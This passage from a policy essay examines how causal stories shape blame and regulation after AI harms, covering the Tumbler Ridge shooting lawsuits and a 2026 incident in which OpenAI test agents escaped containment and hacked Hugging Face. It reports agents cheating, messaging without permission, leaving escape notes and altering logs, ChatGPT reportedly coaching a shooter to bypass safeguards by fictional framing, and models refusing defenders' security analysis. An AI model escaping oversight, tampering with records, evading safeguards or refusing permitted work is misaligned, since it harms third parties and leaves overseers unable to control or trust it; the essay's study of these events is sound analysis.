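The lack of a reporting law would matter most to this group. If the water company had been required to report what happened to its pumps, the electricity company might have kept its engineer. But the lack of a law also helps the defendants, because the water company broke no rule by keeping quiet.

Advocates of corporate accountability would have to show what each company knew and when. A test result that looks alarming after 400 deaths may have looked like one of several hundred minor findings when the lab decided to release the model. The two companies they accused would also have strong reasons to blame each other. If investigators found a memo in which a manager had predicted deaths and gone ahead, the accusation would shift towards intent, and criminal charges would become much more likely.

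This group and the advocates of limits would both blame the lab, but they might not work together easily. Kayser-Bril, who writes for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks talk of AI wiping out civilisation has helped AI companies by drawing politicians' attention away from harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. People who agree with him would not want a campaign about 400 deaths to turn into one about the end of the world.

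### Tumbler Ridge

In the Tumbler Ridge case, unlike the blackout, one person clearly meant to do harm. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The provincial government counted 27 others wounded.

OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. According to one of the lawsuits, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI has said it considered alerting the police but did not (Fortune, 2026). She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting.

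The shooter's intent gives OpenAI a strong initial defence. Hart and Honoré noticed that people who trace causes backwards tend to stop at somebody's voluntary act. Courts often do the same. Colin Doyle, a law professor at LMU, said in a comment published by the university that the American legal system generally disfavours holding a company responsible for the independent actions of others.

The plaintiffs therefore have to explain why anyone should look for causes beyond the shooter, and their account of OpenAI's conduct has become harsher over time. In March, the parents of a critically wounded girl alleged in a British Columbia court that the company had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan an attack. The seven families who sued in California in April added claims that the product was defective and that OpenAI had aided and abetted the shooting.

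In September, thirty people who had been at the school also sued. They accuse OpenAI of making a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). They allege that the company's safety staff recommended telling the police and that its public relations and policy department overruled them.

OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond that public relations played no part in such decisions and that the staff who made them had to weigh warning signs of violence against users' privacy. In Stone's terms, the plaintiffs are trying to move the story from carelessness towards intent. Even if they proved all their allegations, the deaths would still be an unintended result of the company's choice to keep quiet.

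In the autumn *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. It also reported that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and suggested improvements. If these reports are right, OpenAI's product contributed to her preparations, which is more serious than failing to report them.

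OpenAI held the chat logs and asked the court to keep them sealed. On 3 December a federal judge in California refused, partly because much of the material was already public, and set 8 December for their release. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge made an exception for conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the police investigation as a reason for secrecy, but the police had not requested it. Even if a lab has the only full record of what its model did, it may lose control of that record within a year.

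OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police about the account. That is not an admission that a report would have saved anyone. In September the company asked the court to dismiss the California lawsuits. It argued that they belonged in British Columbia because the shooting involved the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In arguing about where to hold a trial, OpenAI also named several other bodies that people might hold partly responsible, including the government that now accuses it.

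The eight-month gap is the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. To blame the deaths on OpenAI's silence, they have to show that the police would have acted on a report in June 2025, and that police action then would still have made a difference the following February. In the Florida State case, OpenAI can say that it did not know what the gunman planned. That is much harder to say here, because OpenAI had found the account worrying enough to ban. The lab in the blackout would have a similar problem with its test results.

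Canadian politicians have mostly adopted the account in which a company failed to act. Two weeks after the shooting, Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, said that Canadians expected AI companies to pass on credible warning signs. He was disappointed that OpenAI had offered no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, also blamed OpenAI for the later lawsuits, saying the company had walked away from mediation.

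The remedies they have pursued suit that account:

- In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34. It would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and set up crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), a safety advocate calls it important but says its effect will depend on details that remain to be worked out.
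- In September British Columbia sued OpenAI for not notifying the authorities, as Moon reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).
- Later that month, after the first *Mother Jones* report, the province asked the federal government to change the criminal law so that someone would be accountable for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).
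- A few days after that, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law, as Karadeglija noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

None of these measures would limit model capabilities. The request to change the criminal law also came after the story had changed from a company that kept quiet to one whose product had allegedly helped the shooter. This is what one would expect if causal stories guide the choice of measures. The evidence is thin, though, because this is only a request, and a government that is suing OpenAI has its own reasons to prefer a harsh account of the company.

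The case also lacks the dispute between lab and deployer that is part of the contest over the blackout. OpenAI both trained and deployed ChatGPT, so it had no separate deployer to blame, and nobody had to decide whether new duties should fall on the lab or on its customer.

### The lab's bind

A lab that tries to show it was not careless can easily make its product look dangerous. Suppose that, after the blackout, the lab says its agent found a course of action that nobody had expected and that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed. People who believe this have less reason to call the lab negligent but more reason to ask whether anyone should be selling such a powerful model. Advocates of a cap on training could quote the lab in support.

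If the lab emphasises human error instead, it will describe the model as a tool that the electricity company used badly, which makes a cap on training look like an overreaction. But people expect the maker of an ordinary tool to test it, warn buyers clearly and act when customers ignore the warnings. Once people agreed that careful managers could have prevented the disaster, they would probably want to know how careful the lab's own managers had been.

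The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say that OpenAI faced a version of this problem before the shooting. They allege that so many ChatGPT users talk about violence that the company would have needed a dedicated team to report them to the police. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* quotes their argument that the public would then have seen that ChatGPT was not the safe product OpenAI sold. This allegation is about motive, and OpenAI denies that public relations affected its decisions. Still, any lab that reports dangerous users to the police will appear more careful but will also reveal how often people use its product to talk about violence.

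AI companies have been able to stress their technology's dangers in some settings and play down its effects in others. Kayser-Bril points out that tobacco companies spent decades asking for more research and that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, while AI executives have warned that their own technology could end civilisation. In court, OpenAI has been much more modest about what ChatGPT can do to people. These positions are consistent, because a company can believe that future models will be dangerous and that its present one did not cause a particular death. After the blackout, however, a lab would be talking about a present model and hundreds of deaths, and the families' lawyers could read its earlier warnings to a jury.

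Kayser-Bril thinks executives used their warnings to their advantage by presenting AI as extremely dangerous and themselves as the only people able to control it. As evidence he cites Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated the warning about extinction in September 2023, praised voluntary rules for AI companies moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. The timing fits his reading, but she may have had other reasons. Executives would also struggle to present themselves as the only people able to control AI if their lab's model had just blacked out a region for three days.

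The lab might do better with a system-failure story. It could truthfully say that someone knew about each of the problems (the test results, the trouble at the water company and the missing approval step), but no one was in a position to see them all together. The natural remedy would be a law requiring companies to report incidents. Such a law might well pass first, because it would be a small burden on the lab, the electricity company could accept it, and corporate-accountability advocates already want one. But the families of the 400 victims would still want to know who was responsible.

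## The OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers, although nobody had told them to. The intrusion hurt no one and was far from a catastrophe, but people offered rival accounts of its cause within days, and members of Congress already had bills they could present as the answer. That makes it the closest thing so far to a real test of the argument about causal stories and AI.

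### What happened

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and it had reduced their safeguards to measure the limits of their abilities. It ran the tests in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. The models got out and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

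Hugging Face disclosed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack, but the company did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it with the attack the next day, and disclosed its part on 21 July.

The intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and used a few accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. Despite the limited damage, the attack was large. According to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, the nonprofit research group METR found that 1,206 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that over 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

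### How OpenAI's account changed

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) presented the intrusion as the unintended result of a narrow goal. It said the models had been "hyperfocused" on the test and had gone to extreme lengths to solve it. OpenAI mentioned the reduced safeguards, but it called the test environment "highly isolated" and concluded mainly that security had to keep pace with the models' growing capabilities. In Stone's terms this is an inadvertent cause, and the statement attributes most of the actions to the models.

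Five weeks later, OpenAI admitted much more in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company now called the intrusion a "warning shot" and blamed it partly on misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued aims their developers did not intend. It said the models had cheated, persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals.

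OpenAI also acknowledged failing to apply the safeguards it uses for released models and to run its monitoring system on these tests. It estimated that the system it had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In late May, one team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed.

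After California sued OpenAI in November, a company spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That is closer to a system-failure story, in which the whole industry shares the problem.

These three versions do not contradict each other, but they suggest different culprits. The August version contains much of what a lawyer would need to argue negligence, including a warning the company had seen and failed to act on.

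### Loss of control or careless containment

People who worry about losing control of AI saw the intrusion as what they had predicted. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, said that no human had been in the loop, nobody had intended the attack, and society does not yet know how to build such agents safely (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI went further, comparing frontier models to biological weapons and renewing a call for an international ban on developing superintelligence (Klonick, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, 2026).

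Security specialists were more inclined to blame the people running the test. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's testing lab and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. Kate Klonick, a law professor, agreed with them, writing that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". She said OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its containment.

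Klonick published her article on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's full report. OpenAI has since said that it had tested the environment and that the models got out through previously unknown flaws. If so, the phrase "left the door open" is a little unfair to the people who built the environment. The evidence of negligence is stronger on two other points. OpenAI was not using its existing monitoring on these tests, and it restarted them after signs of trouble.

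Hanley's idea of a stable cause can be applied here because some of the relevant comparisons exist. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. That makes OpenAI's choice of test conditions a very important cause. But the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) cites a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute that agents using one of the same models took two unsanctioned actions in the institute's own cybersecurity tests. Since the tendency appeared under different testers, it is partly a property of the model.

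Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* makes much the same point without measurements. Its columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argued that labs can be responsible for what their models do even if they don't fully control them. The loss-of-control and negligence accounts are therefore both largely true, as the accounts of the imaginary blackout were.

### The charge of advertising

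Klonick thinks OpenAI's first statement doubled as an advertisement, because admitting that its models had hacked a real business by accident showed customers how capable the models were. OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives security teams access to its models, which in Klonick's view turned the victim into a customer. She adds that OpenAI was about to offer its shares to the public. She thinks OpenAI described its own failure in a tone of awe, but she does not believe it staged the attack. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for warnings that accept an industry's grandest claims and so help to sell its products.

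Some people on social media went further and called the whole episode a marketing stunt. Platformer's columnist found this ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, the models had hacked a partner, and the company had not noticed for days. He also considered a claim closer to Klonick's, that OpenAI might gain from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' abilities. He doubted that the gain could outweigh the harm of having a model it could not control.

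He is probably right about the balance. By late August OpenAI had put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, and by November it was facing California's lawsuit. But a company can choose flattering words for an event it would much rather have avoided. OpenAI used its July statement to encourage other security teams to apply for access to the same class of models, which supports Klonick on this narrower point.

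Hugging Face promoted its own lesson from the attack. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing" that the attack had happened autonomously. He complained, however, that when his staff tried to analyse the attack, the leading American models refused to help because the requests looked like hacking. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead, and Delangue concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. On 27 July the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools, which Platformer's columnist saw mostly as lobbying. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and it had supported them long before the attack.

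### What officials said

On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing. They were worried that the models had overcome the controls on them and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice at the time (letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

Fifteen Republican state attorneys general were harsher, accusing OpenAI of having "unleashed" an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight" in a letter of 3 August from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They argued that the company had been on notice, citing press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop this kind of testing until it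 could show that it could do it safely.

A week later, 29 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI 23 questions. They asked about "any potential negligence" and about what might follow if "a rogue AI model" had defied human commands. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, combined the two ideas when he opened an investigation under consumer-protection law. According to his office, he called the incident an "AI lab leak", which suggests both that something was dangerous and that someone failed to contain it.

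After OpenAI replied, Casar (2026) complained in a second letter, on 2 September, that the company had still not released the logs. The outside investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not study the agents' messages from May. OpenAI had by then published a good deal about its own mistakes, but it still controlled who could see the logs, an advantage that a lab would also have after the blackout.

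California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards, and that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). These allegations describe conduct closer to recklessness and deceit than to carelessness.

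Bonta's case also shows how closely the two main stories can depend on each other. To argue that OpenAI was reckless to test the models without proper safeguards, the state has to show that the models were dangerous, so the complaint describes them as deceptive and destructive.

Officials from both parties blamed OpenAI, as did most Britons in YouGov's August poll, with little sign of the partisan blame that had followed COVID-19. This agreement makes the third step of the argument hard to test. People could blame OpenAI whether they believed the loss-of-control story or the negligence story, so nobody had to settle the cause before deciding whom to blame.

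### The remedies on offer

By early December no new federal law had followed. The main proposals, and California's lawsuit, differ a good deal in whom they would affect.

| Measure | Sponsor | Date | Target | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran (Republican) | Introduced in late June | AI developers | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat) and Moran | Text dated 13 July, introduced 23 July | Companies that sell access to the costliest models | In a House committee |
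| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Grew from a June draft, introduced in about late July | Frontier developers, and states that want their own rules | Not passed; Trahan has proposed changes |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat) and Lawler (Republican) | 3 September | Organisations that deploy AI agents | Not passed |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (Republican) | September | AI developers | Blocked in the Senate |
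| Lawsuit against OpenAI | California's attorney general | 16 November | OpenAI | In court |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) fits the loss-of-control story best. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models and to report certain incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to restrict or stop a model, and ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day. In *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu warned that powerful AI systems could "go rogue". Kennedy's bill fits the same story; *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes it as another shutdown requirement.

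Moran's reporting bill fits a story of negligence or system failure, because it would make companies disclose what outsiders cannot see. The FRONTIER Act overlaps with it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the act covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and as introduced it would stop states from adding their own substantive duties in those areas. None of the main accounts of the intrusion blamed state laws. The limit on state duties came from a separate dispute between Congress and the states, and in November Trahan proposed letting states keep stronger rules.

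California is seeking the usual remedies for negligence and deceit: penalties, an order changing how OpenAI operates, and the profits from practices it considers risky.

The Stop Rogue AI Act takes its title from the loss-of-control story, but its contents are mostly ordinary computer security. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that a federal standards agency would have a year to write guidance on how organisations should list their AI agents, check their behaviour and keep tamper-proof logs. The guidance would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to follow it.

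Tamper-proof logs might have been useful in July, since Casar reports that investigators found agents trying to alter their records. But the bill is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, and the organisation at fault was a lab testing its own models. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. If a remedy for deployers can follow an incident that almost everyone blamed on a lab, then blame does not fully determine whom a new rule will affect. This is a problem for the fifth step.

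### Bills that were older than the intrusion

The press mostly presented the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to the intrusion, but a draft existed before anyone in Congress could have known about the attack. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* described the bill as a means of preventing similar automated hacking. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July in its margins, when the models were still at work. That was three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part.

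Lieu also had in mind the Commerce Department's use of export controls on 12 June against Anthropic's two most powerful models, which led the company to take them offline. Lieu argued that Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument not designed for AI emergencies. Klonick suggested instead that a new kill switch might be unnecessary because such controls in effect already gave the government one.

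Moran's reporting bill and the draft behind the FRONTIER Act also date from June. Of the five bills in the table, only the Stop Rogue AI Act and Kennedy's bill clearly reached Congress after the disclosure with no known earlier version. Most sponsors already had the idea for their bills, and the intrusion gave them a better occasion to pursue it. Kingdon would have expected this, and the double hull has a similar history.

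### Klonick's case against the existential framing

Klonick mainly argues that describing the intrusion as the work of an over-powerful machine "systematically selects for the wrong regulatory responses". A kill switch addresses a model too powerful to control, but she thinks the intrusion revealed a company that had cut corners, with no outside oversight, no duty to disclose in advance what it was doing and no clear liability to the third party it harmed. She wants incident reporting, independent audits of containment, liability rules and security standards for internal tests. She adds that a bad choice could last for years, because governments find it hard to replace a regulatory system once people have organised around it, and gives website cookie notices as an example.

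Her criticism of the kill switch is largely right. OpenAI could already stop its tests, and it began stopping them on the day its security alert led to an investigation. Its problem was taking so long to notice. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a similar criticism for a different reason. He argued that models cannot yet escape being shut down and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead.

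The bill might not have applied. It excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was running a structured test. It also covers only models that a company offers to others and that earn it at least $500 million a year. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. A government lawyer would have some room to argue that the bill did apply, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's live servers were not one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, also played a smaller part in the attack. But if Congress had designed the bill around this event, it would surely have made clear whether the bill applied.

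It is harder to show that the existential framing led to the kill switch. OpenAI's July statement cannot have led to it, because the draft already existed. Lieu's language suggests that a broader fear of powerful AI inspired it. But the bill also includes incident reporting, one of the remedies Klonick prefers, although the exemption for tests would weaken the reporting.

Several people who told the frightening story also asked for Klonick's sort of remedy, so a person can want standard safety rules for the labs without believing that they are ordinary firms. Trahan told Nextgov that the intrusion was a preview of catastrophic risk, and her bill is about audits and disclosure. Soon after the news broke, Casar said he wanted to avoid "absolute disaster" and called for independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents.

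Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter from dozens of groups, attributed the incident to OpenAI's decisions about the model, the test and the safeguards. Two of the signatories, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, had endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act eight days earlier. The Future of Life Institute, which works on extinction risk, also signed, as did consumer and climate groups. Corporate-accountability advocates and people who fear advanced AI may find it easier to work together than the blackout suggested, at least while they are asking for an investigation and general safeguards.

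A negligence story can lead to severe remedies. The fifteen attorneys general accused OpenAI of lacking reasonable controls and requested an immediate halt to a whole class of tests. A halt would perhaps be unwise, since labs use such tests to find out what their models can do before releasing them.

The intrusion gives Klonick good reasons to think that a kill switch would have been the wrong remedy, but it provides little evidence that the existential framing generally leads to wrong remedies. People paired causal stories with policy instruments fairly freely.

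### How much Washington cared about the cause

Klonick also observed that lawmakers in Washington were much less interested in how the intrusion happened than in using it to revive legislation. This is in tension with her warning about framing, because if lawmakers ignored the cause, OpenAI's description of it had little influence on their choice of remedy.

Her observation was accurate for the first week, but she made it before most of the official letters arrived. Casar and his colleagues asked when the agent began trying to get out, what rewards the test offered it, whether anyone had warned the company, and whether OpenAI had expected its models to cheat. The attorneys general demanded records of earlier incidents and of complaints from staff. These are detailed questions about cause, and the people asking them seem to have wanted answers, though some presumably also wanted to embarrass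 OpenAI.

The bills were less responsive. Lieu and Moran introduced theirs two days after OpenAI said publicly that the attack began in a test, and at the end of November Broadband Breakfast found that it still exempted testing. Perhaps they had no time to revise it in July, or they wanted labs to keep testing without fear of penalties. Either way, the bill did not match their account of the event. The sponsor of a bill only needs an event that shows the danger is real, whereas investigators and courts have to establish what a company did before holding it responsible.

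Politics may also have mattered more than any story. The week Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill, American officials were urging other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to AI. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill before the session ended. He will have more influence in January as the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus. Giella notes that Democrats will then control both chambers, but that President Trump has threatened to veto their bills.

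### What one intrusion cannot show

The intrusion drew far more official attention than the AI attacks of the previous winter, but Anthropic's Mythos had already alarmed national security officials in the spring, and the export controls of June had started an argument about emergency powers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the intrusion might not prompt regulation by itself but came after several other "wake-up moments". Nobody can tell what Congress would have done about the intrusion alone. Congress had passed none of the bills by early December, so it is also too early to say which remedy will win.

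The biggest gap is that the case cannot show how people would divide blame between a lab and a business deploying its model. OpenAI both trained the models and ran them, so there is no counterpart to the electricity company in the blackout. No outside customer had switched off a safeguard, and no user had typed an ambiguous instruction. The only other party Casar criticised was the maker of some software that OpenAI relied on.

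The damage was also too small to show how people behave after mass harm. No bereaved families were demanding to know who was responsible, and Hugging Face, the main victim, was on good terms with OpenAI, whose models had attacked it. Delangue even supplied a friendly quotation for OpenAI's announcement. An electricity company facing lawsuits over 400 deaths would be unlikely to do the same for the lab involved.
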